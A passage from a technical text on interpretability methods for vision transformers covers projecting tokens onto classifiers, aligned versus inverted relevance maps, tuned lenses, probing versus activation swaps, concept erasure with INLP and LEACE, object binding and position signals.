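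Patches that show the object reached high scores in earlier blocks than background patches did. In the last block, 71.91% of object tokens and 56.24% of background tokens ranked the correct class first. Removing the background from the input lowered the rate for object tokens to 44.70%. Removing the object lowered the rate for background tokens to 38.68%, which is still far above chance. A patch of water may therefore score high for "boat" only because boats are often on water.

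### What attention layers and MLPs write

Vilas and colleagues also projected the outputs and weights of individual layers. They treat each MLP neuron as a pair of vectors, a "key" (its row of $W_1$) and a "value" (its column of $W_2$). They divide attention layers into keys and values in a similar way, using the matrix that produces the heads' values and the output matrix. Three measures then compare the two types of layer:

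| Measure | What it counts | Attention layers | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class similarity change rate | Tokens whose correct-class score is higher in the layer's output than in its input | Above chance in at least some blocks | Below chance, except for a peak around the penultimate block |
| Class-value agreement | For each class, the closest match between its direction and any one value vector in the layer | Lower peaks | Higher peaks, in late blocks |
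| Key-value agreement rate | Tokens whose five most active keys belong to values that promote the correct class | Higher in early blocks, with a peak in the last blocks | A peak in the penultimate blocks, generally lower |

They conclude that MLPs make strong categorical updates late in the network, while attention layers make weaker updates that start earlier and reach more tokens. The model that averages its patch tokens was an exception on most measures.

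The value vectors of late MLPs often promote related classes. One in block 11 of the ViT-B/32 promotes rackets, tennis balls, ping-pong balls, volleyballs and croquet balls. Another, in the ViT-B/16, promotes guinea pigs, beavers, hares and hamsters, but also catamarans. In penultimate MLPs, the layer's top class was also the top class of at least one of its five most active value vectors in 50 to 70% of cases. In attention layers, more than 70% of outputs had a top class that matched none of the five most active value vectors, in all but one model.

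The claim that attention makes weaker updates is less secure than the claim about MLPs. Each MLP neuron has its own non-linear function, so its value vector is well defined. An attention head applies no such function to its values, and its output depends only on the product $W_{VO}$. Rotating the head's 64 value coordinates and undoing the rotation in the output matrix therefore changes its value vectors but not what the head does. For example, if two value vectors lie at 45 degrees to the direction for "dog", one on either side, each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to it. A suitable rotation points one of them exactly along "dog" and the other at right angles to it, which raises the best match from 0.71 to 1. The two agreement measures may therefore understate what attention layers write.

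MLPs also have four times as many value vectors to search for a match, but this matters less. With random vectors of width 768, the best match among 3,072 would have a cosine of about 0.13, compared with about 0.11 among 768.

The change rate may also be misleading, because in the notation of Vilas and colleagues, a layer's output appears to be only what the layer adds. If so, a layer that adds 3 to a score of 10 counts as lowering it, because 3 is less than 10. A rate below chance would then not mean that most MLPs push tokens away from the correct class.

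A further comparison avoids these problems by measuring how often the top class of the residual stream matches the top class of what a layer has just added. For MLPs, the match was most frequent in block 11 of 12 (or close to the end in the ViT-L), and for attention, in the last block. One would expect this if late MLPs write class information to patch tokens and the last attention layer moves it to the class token. The second-order effects of neurons in CLIP suggested the same order. In the model that averages its patch tokens, the MLP match instead peaked in the last block, where the MLP's additions to patch tokens can still affect the answer.

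### Which tokens matter to the decision?

Vilas and colleagues claim that the projection identifies the tokens that matter to the model's decision better than linear probes do. They trained a separate probe for every token position and layer of the ViT-B/32, using ten images per class. In some inner layers, the probes classified images more accurately than the projection did. They then ranked the tokens of each image by their probe scores, removed them one by one and recorded the model's accuracy. The probe scores did not significantly predict which removals would lower accuracy.

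When the researchers removed tokens by their own ranking, accuracy averaged 83.63% over the whole sequence of removals if the least important tokens went first and 41.28% if the most important went first. To rank the patches, they projected the class token at each block, computed the loss for the correct class, and used the gradient to estimate how that loss would change if the class token attended more to a given patch. They did not use the patch tokens' own class scores. Their ranking therefore measures a patch's estimated effect on the class token, unlike the probe ranking, which is based on how easily the class can be read from the patch. The experiment is good evidence that a decodable token need not matter to the decision. It doesn't show that the projection is better than a probe, because a ranking by the patches' own projected scores might have failed too.

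### Aligned and inverted maps

If one projects every patch token and plots the score for the correct class, one might expect the object to stand out as the bright part of the map. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, checked this in dozens of models. For each image I, they averaged the correct-class scores over the object's tokens ($S_{obj}$) and over the background tokens ($S_{bg}$). Their measure is the share of images in a set $\mathcal I$ in which the object has the higher average:

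$$\mathcal A = \frac{|\{I\in\mathcal I:\ S_{obj}[I]>S_{bg}[I]\}|}{|\mathcal I|}$$

They call a model aligned if $\mathcal A$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and "unexplainable" in between. For most models, they used the tokens before the last block, because the last block's patch tokens do not affect the training loss. The accuracies in the table are for the same images.

| Model | $\mathcal A$ (%) | Accuracy (%) |
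|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 98.4 | 91.2 |
| ViT-S/16, trained on ImageNet only | 98.4 | 89.7 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| DINOv2-g/14 | 75.6 | 93.1 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5 | 92.6 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 6.4 | 92.4 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4 | 90.6 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 4.3 | – |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0 | – |

About 98% is typical of supervised ViTs, but there are exceptions. DeiT-S/16 has the same basic architecture as the ViT-S/16 in the table, was also trained only on ImageNet and is about as accurate, yet its maps are almost always inverted. The same is true of a ViT-B/16 trained with SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), a method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The maps of all the CLIP-type models were also inverted. For a given architecture, more training data and longer training tended to strengthen the inversion.

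Schaffer and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Differences in token length don't account for the inverted classifiers, since cosine similarity, which ignores length, gave nearly the same results. High-norm background tokens don't seem to be responsible either. DINOv2-L/14, for example, did not become aligned when trained with registers, and $\mathcal A$ fell to 41.1%. CLIP's loss isn't necessary for the inversion, since a model the researchers trained with SigLIP, a different loss for matching images and text, had an $\mathcal A$ of 22.5%.

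An inverted map can still show where the object is. In DeiT-S/16, the average score was −4.73 on object tokens and −0.57 on background tokens. With an $\mathcal A$ of 1.4%, one could locate the object quite reliably by looking for the dark part of the map. An $\mathcal A$ near 50% is harder to interpret because opposite patterns can cancel out. In DINOv2-L/14, before the last block, the maps were inverted for animals but showed no clear tendency for other classes.

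### Why the same task allows opposite maps

To find out what determines the direction, Schaffer and colleagues trained small ViTs (12 blocks, width 24) on synthetic images. Each image was 20 by 20 pixels of random noise with an 8-by-8 object at a random position. Some models learned to classify the object into one of 10 or 20 classes, and others learned to match the image to a vector that stood in for a caption. The researchers changed how strongly the object's pixels varied compared with the background, and trained each of 147 configurations from three random starting points.

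Classifiers tended to produce aligned maps when the object varied little and inverted maps when it varied a lot. When object and background varied about equally, $\mathcal A$ was usually near the middle. The matching models instead tended to produce inverted maps at both extremes and aligned maps in between. In one configuration, however, the three starting points produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model, although models trained on the same task performed about equally well. So the data and the training objective make one type of map more likely but don't determine it. Noise patterns are too unlike photographs for these experiments to explain why CLIP in particular is inverted.

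The researchers also proved that a model can solve a task optimally with either kind of map. In their task, the image is a row of N numbers, of which one comes from the object and the rest from background noise. The object's value follows a bell curve that depends on its class i. The best possible classifier is

$$p(i\mid z)=\mathrm{softmax}_i\Big(\log\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\psi_{i,n}}+\beta_i\Big)$$

Up to a constant factor, $e^{\psi_{i,n}}$ is how much more likely the number at position n is under class i than under the background. The term $\beta_i$ adjusts for how common the class is and how widely its values spread. A transformer with one attention layer can compute this exactly. Each patch token starts with evidence $e^{\psi_{i,n}}$ for every class. Attention sums this evidence over all patches and scales the sum by a number α, and the classifier divides by α before taking the logarithm.

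Suppose there are four patches, with evidence of 1, 1 and 1 for the background and 5 for the object. The total is 8. The class token starts without any evidence and receives 8α, from which the classifier recovers 8. Each patch token receives the same 8α but also keeps its own evidence. Before the logarithm, which doesn't change the order, the classifier gives these scores:

| α | Class token | Each background patch | Object patch |
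|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| −1 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 100 | 8 | 8.01 | 8.05 |

The class token's score is the same in every row, so training does not favor any value of α. Yet the object patch scores highest in the first row, lowest in the second and almost the same as the others in the third. Schaffer and colleagues prove that, on average over images, the map is aligned for every positive α and inverted for every α of −1 or less. As the magnitude of α grows, the difference between object and background disappears. The toy model has only one attention layer and more dimensions than classes, and the proof shows which maps are possible without establishing which one a real model will learn.

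### What a projected score establishes

The patch tokens in the toy example hold the same evidence in all three cases. For α = −1, attention reverses the sign of the evidence as it moves it to the class token, and the classifier reverses it back. Applying the classifier directly to a patch token skips the first reversal, so the evidence comes out with the wrong sign.

The same reasoning applies to larger models, where a patch token reaches the class token only through a head's matrix $W_{VO}$, and only the token's product with this matrix has to lie in a direction that the classifier uses. In CLIP, projecting a patch directly leaves out $W_{VO}$, which is part of the patch's contribution through a head. This probably explains why Gandelsman and colleagues could outline objects well with maps of these contributions, even though the direct projection in CLIP is inverted. The attention weights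 may also have helped, if the heads attended mostly to the object.

A projected score measures how well a token aligns with an output direction. A high score shows that the class can be decoded from the token with that readout, but not that the model uses the token. If the score is low, the information may still be present in another direction, including the opposite one. Before interpreting a map, researchers should compute $\mathcal A$ for that model and layer, and for separate groups of classes.

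The results of Vilas and colleagues mostly stand for the models they studied, since versions of their ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 all have an $\mathcal A$ above 97% in the later study. However, identifiability compares the scores of different classes on one token, while $\mathcal A$ compares the scores of different tokens for one class. The fall to 0.12% shows only that the tokens no longer aligned with the correct class without attention between patches. A trained probe might still have found some class information in them.

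### Trained translators

One remedy is to learn how each layer's directions correspond to those of the final layer. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues puts a learned matrix and a learned constant vector, together called a translator, in front of the projection:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h+b_\ell)$$

The constant $b_\ell$ represents what later layers add on average. The plain projection sets those additions to zero, which is as arbitrary as it is in zero ablation. The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for layers representing the same information in different directions. The lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction, not the correct label, so training does little to teach the translator information that the model doesn't use.

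In language models, the translators predicted the final output much better than the plain projection did. They also reduced the projection's bias toward certain words, which had been 4 or 5 bits in most layers of one model. To test whether the lens relies on the same features as the model, the researchers removed the directions that most influenced the lens. Removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

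The tuned lens has to be trained, so it loses the main advantage of the plain projection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that training the lens to match the final prediction can make it hide the intermediate steps, and cites evidence that it skips them more than the plain projection does.

Patch tokens pose an additional problem because an image classifier doesn't make a separate prediction for each patch, as a language model does for each token. If the training target is the class of the whole image, the translator learns to predict "boat" from water as well as from the boat. It could correct an inverted map, but it could also remove the differences between object and background that the map should show.

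Evidence on visual tokens inside language models is discouraging too. *LatentLens* (2026) trained translators on about 1.15 million such tokens. The translators beat the plain projection by 1.8 points for one combination of vision encoder and language model, and did worse than it for the other three. The paper's own readout did far better on all four, so the tokens did hold readable information despite the projection's poor results.

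### Pictures instead of classes

Projecting a token onto a classifier is also limited to the classifier's own classes. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) replaces the classifier with an image generator. It studies the CLIP encoder of Kandinsky 2.2, a system that can turn CLIP's image vectors back into pictures. Pictures generated from the residual stream began to resemble the input around layer 30 of 48. The outputs of single attention heads, however, mostly produced pictures that resembled one another and had little to do with the input.

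Their Diffusion Steering Lens isolates and strengthens one component's direct contribution. The researchers run the model on the image and on random noise, and record the component's outputs x and x*. In the noise run, they then replace x* with

$$x_{new}=x^*+\alpha\,(x-x^*)$$

where α = 100. They hold the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values from the noise run, so that only the direct effect reaches the end, and the generator draws the result. With a small α the pictures were noisy, and above 10 they became stable. The reason may be that the strengthened difference then dominates the token, so that after normalisation little else remains.

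To test the pictures, Takatsuki and colleagues pasted objects such as a flower onto photographs and used a vision-language model to pick out the heads whose pictures clearly showed the pasted object. Removing these heads moved CLIP's output back towards its output for the original photograph. The effect was larger than when they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, and close to the effect of removing heads chosen directly for their influence on the output. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the whole input also tended to have a larger effect, though removing some of them had little effect, possibly because of self-repair.

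The method needs a generator trained for the particular encoder, which most vision transformers lack. Multiplying a difference by 100 may change its content, and the generator can add details of its own. The lens shows only direct effects. It also doesn't solve the problem of inverted maps, since Takatsuki and colleagues leave visualising patch tokens to future work.

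## What does it mean when a probe and an intervention disagree?

A probe shows whether a readout can recover a property from a site, and swapping activations between images shows whether that site affects the answer. Either test can succeed where the other fails. In a supervised ViT that classifies its class token, the architecture alone provides an example of each combination:

| Property and site | Can a linear probe recover it? | Can swapping the site change the answer? |
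|---|---|---|
| The image's class, on the class token after the last block | Yes | Yes |
| The image's class, on a patch token after the last block | Often | No |
| Whether the leftmost and rightmost patches have the same colour, on the leftmost patch's token before the first block | No | Yes |
| The number of dogs, on the class token before the first block | No | No |

After the last block, a probe can often read the right class from the patch tokens, but changing those tokens doesn't affect the prediction because no attention layer remains to carry their information to the classifier. Before the first block, the class token is the same vector for every image, so neither a probe nor an intervention would find class information in it.

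When a vision transformer judges whether two patches are the same colour, the left patch's token starts out holding only its own colour. If red and blue are equally common, that colour doesn't indicate whether the patches match, so even a probe of unlimited capacity could only guess. But if the model compares the patches correctly, swapping the left token from red to blue will change its answer. The results differ because the probe uses only the left token, while the swap tests that token in combination with the rest of the image.

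In the middle layers, the architecture doesn't determine what a probe or an intervention should find. A disagreement between them there may reveal something about the model, but it may also come from a weak probe or an unsuitable swap.

### Six swaps in a counting model

Huang and Chang found mismatches of both kinds in their ViT-B/32, which counts one to ten black shapes. They generated 1,000 images, 100 for each count, and used 750 for training and 250 for testing. Each shape is a square that fills one patch or a rectangle that fills three, so a swap can replace exactly one object.

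In their main example, the clean image contains a square and a rectangle, and the corrupted image contains only the square. They made six swaps at each layer and recorded the difference between the scores for "two" and "one".

| Activations swapped | Direction | Change in prediction | Layers with this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Clean into corrupted | 1 to 2 | Early |
| Empty patches in the rectangle's place | Corrupted into clean | 2 to 1 | Early |
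| Square | Clean into corrupted | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| Square | Corrupted into clean | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| Class token | Clean into corrupted | 1 to 2 | Final |
| Class token | Corrupted into clean | 2 to 1 | Final |

The results for the square are surprising because both images contain the same square in the same place. By the middle layers, the square's token must hold some information about the rest of the image.

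Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token, using the class token, one random object token and one random background token from each image. All the probes had low accuracy in the early layers. In the middle layers, the count was easy to decode from the class token but not from object tokens, even though swapping had an effect for object tokens and not for the class token. In the final layers, accuracy on object tokens exceeded 90%, but swapping them no longer had an effect.

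Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention uses the object tokens to update the count on the class token. Swapping the class token there would then have little effect, because attention is still updating it. By the final layers, attention would no longer move the count from the patches to the class token. They call this interpretation preliminary.

### What does the square's token carry?

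Further image pairs show that the middle-layer swaps don't transfer the full count. In one pair, the clean image had a rectangle and two squares, and the corrupted image had only the rectangle. Swapping in the rectangle's tokens from the clean image raised the prediction from 1 to 2, never to 3. With three squares in the clean image, the same swap again raised it only to 2. Across the three examples, swapping in the shared object's tokens raised the prediction by one whether the clean image showed two, three or four objects.

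This pattern would fit a token that encodes only whether its object is alone. A ten-way probe on such a token could identify images with one object but would be at chance among the other nine counts, for an accuracy of 20%. The low probe accuracy would then be consistent with the successful swap, which only had to move the prediction from "one" to "two". A fairer comparison would train the probe to distinguish only those two counts.

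Another pair suggests that the tokens hold somewhat more than this. When the corrupted image lacked the rectangle but kept two squares, swapping in both squares' tokens raised the prediction from 2 to 3. The tokens might also hold the amount of black in the image, which falls whenever an object disappears. Replacing a rectangle with three separate squares could test this, because it changes the count but not the number of black patches.

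### Spread out, non-linear or overwritten?

Several object tokens may each hold part of the count. A probe on one random token would then do poorly, even if a probe on all the object tokens could recover the count exactly. Swapping one token could still change the total.

The probe would also fail if the information were encoded non-linearly. In the earlier example of two neighbouring colours, a linear probe could not compute whether they matched, although an MLP easily could. The probe may also have had too few examples, since it had to fit about 7,700 weights to 750 training images. Because the images are synthetic, researchers could generate many thousands more and compare linear with non-linear probes on the same tokens.

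The class token's mismatch may instead occur because later heads override the swapped count. Suppose the class token favours "two" by 1 unit in a middle layer, and later heads add 4 more units after reading the patch tokens. Swapping in a class token that favours "one" by 1 unit reduces the final lead from 5 to 3, so the model still answers "two". One could test this by making the swap and also stopping the class token from attending to patches in later layers. If the prediction then follows the swapped token, the model can use the count stored there, even if later heads normally override it.

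Redundancy could explain why swapping late object tokens has no effect, because background tokens also hold the count by then. A ViT-B/32 has 49 patch tokens at the usual image size, so swapping one leaves 48 with the original count. The architecture guarantees no effect after the last block, but attention could still read the swapped tokens in the blocks just before it. Swapping all patch tokens at once in those blocks would better test whether the model still uses them.

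Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied how a visual cue's influence spreads in image classifiers, including vision transformers. They ran each model on an image and on a copy without some cue, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer, they replaced only the activations in the cue's original place with those from the copy. If z is the score of the originally predicted class, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes at layer ℓ is

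$$W_\ell=\frac{z_{original}-z_{replaced,\ell}}{z_{original}-z_{cue\ removed}}$$

If removing the cue from the image lowers the score from 8 to 5, and replacing its activations at some layer lowers it only to 7.7, then W is 0.1. Wang and Lu also measured what share of the difference between the two runs lies in the cue's original position. This share began to fall before W did, so information about the cue first spread to other positions and only later became impossible to remove by replacing activations at the original one. In a ViT that classifies from its class token, W must reach zero after the last block, so only the earlier decline is evidence of what the model learned.

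The same process could explain why swapping the rectangle works only in early layers and swapping the square works in the middle layers. Information about the rectangle starts on the rectangle's tokens, and attention then moves some of it to the square's tokens.

All of Huang and Chang's evidence comes from one trained model. They found the same pattern across the 20 image pairs they checked, so it is probably not an accident of one pair, but this doesn't show that another model would count the same way. In their same-different experiments, Lepori and colleagues also found a property that was decodable but apparently unused, so that mismatch, at least, is not unique to the counting model.

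### Erasing what a probe found

One can remove the information that a probe uses and measure how much worse the model performs, instead of comparing the probe with a separate swap. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach in *Amnesic Probing*, using the language model BERT. They erased a property from the activations, ran the rest of the model, and checked whether it still predicted the right words.

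For the erasure they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes one set of probe directions at a time. For a property with two values, a linear probe has one direction w. If w has length 1, INLP replaces every activation h with

$$h' = h-(w^\top h)\,w$$

so that this probe no longer receives any information. A new probe may find the property along another direction, so INLP trains one on the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

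Elazar and colleagues compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions. The unedited model predicted about 94% of words correctly in this test.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
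| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but erasing it did no harm. Erasing part of speech did much more damage than random removal, which is good evidence that the model used it. The result for grammatical relations provides little evidence either way, because INLP removed nearly the whole vector and random removal was almost as destructive.

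A newer method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removes much less. It relies on a theorem in *LEACE* (2023): no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. Among all linear edits that make these averages equal, LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least:

$$r(h)=h-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(h-\mu)$$

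Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. The matrix $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of the square root of Σ, and multiplying by it rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the directions that correlate with the property, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling before the formula subtracts the result.

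For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is z + b, where z is 1 if the image shows a dog and −1 if it doesn't, and b is the image's brightness. The second is b, which is unrelated to z. Setting the first coordinate to zero would remove z but also remove b from that coordinate, which is a larger change than necessary. LEACE instead changes (z + b, b) to (b, b), which removes only z.

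### When erasure damages something else

An eraser that removes more than the property makes the property seem more important than it is. It can also point to the wrong layer. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment and found that 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without completely erasing the property, whereas LEACE removed 17. INLP did the most damage in layer 6 and LEACE in layer 11. Someone who used only INLP might have concluded that BERT relies on part of speech mainly in the middle of the network.

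The extra damage is partly due to the probes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a probe gives weight to other features even in a setup designed to favour the right ones. Further rounds of INLP can add to the damage. According to *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026), rounds run after the linear information is gone can act like random projections, so the number of rounds doesn't show how many dimensions the property occupies. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that INLP makes random changes to the activations, and that LEACE and a simpler method, mean projection, are more targeted.

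LEACE still can't separate properties that occur together in the data. If most dogs in the images stand on grass, erasing information about dogs also erases some information about grass.

### When erasure leaves something behind

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that linear erasure doesn't make the activations independent of the property, and that non-linear classifiers may still recover it. In the two-colour example, the average token is (0, 0) whether or not the colours match, so LEACE would change nothing and the MLP would still compute whether they match. If a linear probe misses a property, erasing what the probe can find doesn't test whether the model uses that property.

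In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), removing one of the 2,500 dimensions of small greyscale photographs of faces was enough to lower a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting glasses or smiles to within one point of always guessing the more common answer. The other 2,499 dimensions probably still contain some information about the glasses.

A network can also make erased information easy to read again. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers may have used non-linear traces in the edited activations. *LEACE* erased the property at every layer to keep it from returning, recalculating each eraser after editing the earlier layers.

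Information that returns in this way can be enough for the model to work normally, but a new probe may also find traces that the model cannot use. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore recommends checking erasure with probes that have never trained on edited activations, since the model's weights don't adapt to those activations either. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that a more powerful eraser may remove more of the property but also do more damage to everything else.

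All of these problems can arise in a transformer that processes images. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examines AION-1, which has 12 blocks and combines patch tokens from a galaxy image with measurements of the galaxy's brightness. It predicts redshift, the stretching of the galaxy's light, which indicates distance. Adding the image raised the share of variance in redshift that the model explained (R²) from 0.869 to 0.931.

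One head in the first block was the best site for decoding a galaxy's apparent size, meaning how far its light spreads across the picture (R² of 0.767, against 0.643 for the next head). Ablating that head had a negligible effect on redshift predictions. But the model did depend on apparent size, since replacing each picture with a small blurred spot of the same brightness lowered the R² of its redshift predictions to 0.556, with the largest drop for the most extended galaxies. After the researchers used a linear method to erase the size information from the block's output, a probe could recover it one layer later. The small effect of ablating the head therefore reflects redundancy.

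Another head in the same block was necessary for most of the benefit from the picture, particularly for dusty galaxies, but probes recovered little information about dust from that head's output. None of the astronomical calculations that Zhang and colleagues tested explained what the head does. It may seem "used but not decodable" just because they haven't yet probed for the right property.

### Which patches belong to the same object?

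The choice of probe matters even more for a relation between two tokens. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether ViTs represent which patches belong to the same object, a grouping that psychologists call binding. For two patch tokens x and y, their main probe estimates the probability of "same object" as

$$p=\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\,y+b)$$

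where σ turns a score into a probability. The probe maps both tokens into a smaller space and measures how well they match there. In layer 18 of DINOv2-L, it was correct for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would be correct for 72.6%, and a threshold on the distance between the two embeddings reached 77.2%. The best layers of a supervised ViT-L and a CLIP ViT-L reached 84.2% and 82.9%, but an MAE only 76.3%.

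A linear probe did much worse, but it cannot express this relation. It gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. If patches of one dog score 1 and patches of another score 3, two patches from the first dog total 2, two from the second total 6, and one from each total 4. The mixed pair's total is always halfway between the same-dog totals, so no threshold can put both same-dog pairs on one side and the mixed pair on the other. The linear probe's failure is therefore not evidence about the model.

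Li and colleagues tested whether the signal matters by taking the part of each token that the probe uses and shuffling it among the patches of an image. They then trained new linear readouts to label each patch with its category (semantic segmentation) or to separate individual objects (instance segmentation). They also measured the DINO training loss.

| Share of patches shuffled | Semantic segmentation (%) | Instance segmentation (%) | DINO loss |
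|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |

The damage shows that the shuffled part contains something useful, but not that this is object identity. Semantic segmentation also suffered, even though it doesn't require telling one car from another, so the shuffled part probably includes information about categories. Li and colleagues don't report shuffling a random part of each token of the same size, which would show how much damage a disruption that large does regardless of what it disrupts. They retrained the segmentation readouts, so the two segmentation scores measure what a new readout can recover, and only the DINO loss measures the model's own output. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

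Another test used human-drawn outlines to give every patch of an object the average of that object's binding signals. This raised the instance score to 37.0%, as one might expect, because the outlines give the readout information about which patches belong together.

### What the 90% figure hid

A probe that correctly classified every pair from different objects could reach 90.2% accuracy while recognising just 64% of same-object pairs, because same-object pairs made up only 27.4% of the total. Nearby patches may also account for most of the same-object pairs the probe recognised, since two patches of one object are usually close together.

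Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined this by training similar probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. Within a given range of object sizes, the average probability that the probe gave to "same object" fell with the distance d between two patches of the same object, roughly as

$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

The constant λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level it approaches at large distances. In layer 6 of DINOv3-L, for objects of at least 64 patches, the probability fell from 0.74 for patches less than 3 apart to 0.50 for those 22 to 32 apart. The curves for smaller objects were similar. The decline also appeared in DINOv2 and CLIP, with three types of probe, and on a second dataset. Larger objects contain more pairs of distant patches, so accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5%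 for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest.

Singal also found that the probes were worse at separating two objects of the same category, such as two cars. In the two DINO models, their accuracy was 12 to 13 points lower than for objects of different categories. With a simple similarity threshold, the gap was only 5 to 6 points. Singal concludes that the signal consists of local coherence, which fades with distance, and a weaker part that reflects category and doesn't fade with distance.

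The decline with distance is well supported, but part of it may come from the probes. Nearby pairs belong to the same object more often than distant ones, and tokens hold information about position, so a probe can learn to treat distance itself as evidence. Using three types of probe doesn't rule this out, because all of them were trained on pairs with the same imbalance. Training on same-object and different-object pairs matched for distance would rule it out. The constant c, about 0.43 on the second dataset, indicates binding only if equally distant patches of different objects score lower, so that comparison is also needed.

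Singal doesn't claim to know what causes the decline and suggests disrupting the model's position information to investigate. A more direct test of whether the model uses object identity would use an image with two identical cars. One could swap the two cars' binding signals in a middle layer, leave the rest of their tokens unchanged, and check whether later attention between patches follows the swapped signals.

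## How do the methods combine to locate one property, the position of a patch?

Attention treats its tokens as an unordered set, so without a position signal, a vision transformer has only clues in the picture to tell where each patch came from. Position is a good property on which to combine the methods because researchers know exactly where this signal enters the model and can switch it off. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) combines them in trained Base and Small ViTs. It mainly compares four models that add a position vector to each patch at the input with four that rotate queries and keys in every block.

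### Two kinds of position signal

The added scheme is the usual position embedding, a vector $p_{r,c}$ added to the patch in row r and column c. Suppose a photograph has two identical patches of blue sky in rows 2 and 9 of column 5, both with patch embedding x. They enter the first block as $x+p_{2,5}$ and $x+p_{9,5}$, so they already differ there, and later blocks don't add the position embedding again.

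The rotary scheme leaves the tokens alone, and the two sky patches enter the first block as identical vectors. Each attention head splits its 64-number queries and keys into 32 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates 16 of these points by an angle proportional to the patch's row, and the other 16 by an angle proportional to its column. For one row pair that turns by an angle θ per row, the contribution to the attention score between patches i and j is

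$$(R_{r_i\theta}\,q_i)^\top(R_{r_j\theta}\,k_j)=q_i^\top R_{(r_j-r_i)\theta}\,k_j$$

where $R_\varphi$ is a rotation by φ. Suppose θ is 30 degrees and both points are (1, 0) before rotation. For patches in rows 2 and 3, the rotations are 60 and 90 degrees, and the product is cos 30° = 0.87. Rows 7 and 8 also give 0.87, while rows 2 and 5 give cos 90° = 0. The score depends only on how far apart the patches are. The head does not rotate its values, so position can reach the residual stream only through the attention weights.

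### Measuring structure without measuring likeness

If tokens hold their position in a grid-like form, patches that are close together should have similar tokens. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, turned this into a measure called the spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC):

$$\mathrm{SSDC}=\rho_{Spearman}\big(\{S_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{-D_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

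$S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of tokens i and j, and $D_{ij}$ is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. Spearman's correlation compares only rankings. For example, three patches in columns 1, 2 and 4 of the same row form pairs at distances of 1, 2 and 3. If the similarities are 0.9 for the closest pair, 0.6 for the next and 0.2 for the farthest, SSDC is 1. Reversing the similarities would make it −1.

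A high SSDC on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that a model encodes position, because neighbouring patches of a photograph tend to look alike. Mannes measured 0.57 to 0.64 even in untrained models without any position signal. Shuffling the patches' content after the patch embedding, while leaving the position signal attached to each place in the sequence, removes this problem. Neighbouring places then hold unrelated pieces of the picture, so any similarity that still follows the grid must come from the position signal. With this control, models that Mannes had trained without position signals scored close to zero at every layer. Mannes and colleagues used the control for all their SSDC measurements and position probes. They also measured a floor by removing the position signal from the shuffled images.

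Their probes predict a patch's exact position (one of 196) or its row or column (one of 14). The researchers also permuted the added vectors, so that each place had a fixed vector but neighbouring places no longer had similar ones. The probe still identified the exact position almost every time, but SSDC fell to about 0.01. The two can disagree because SSDC requires the differences between places to follow the grid, and the probe only requires that there be some difference.

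### From depth to components

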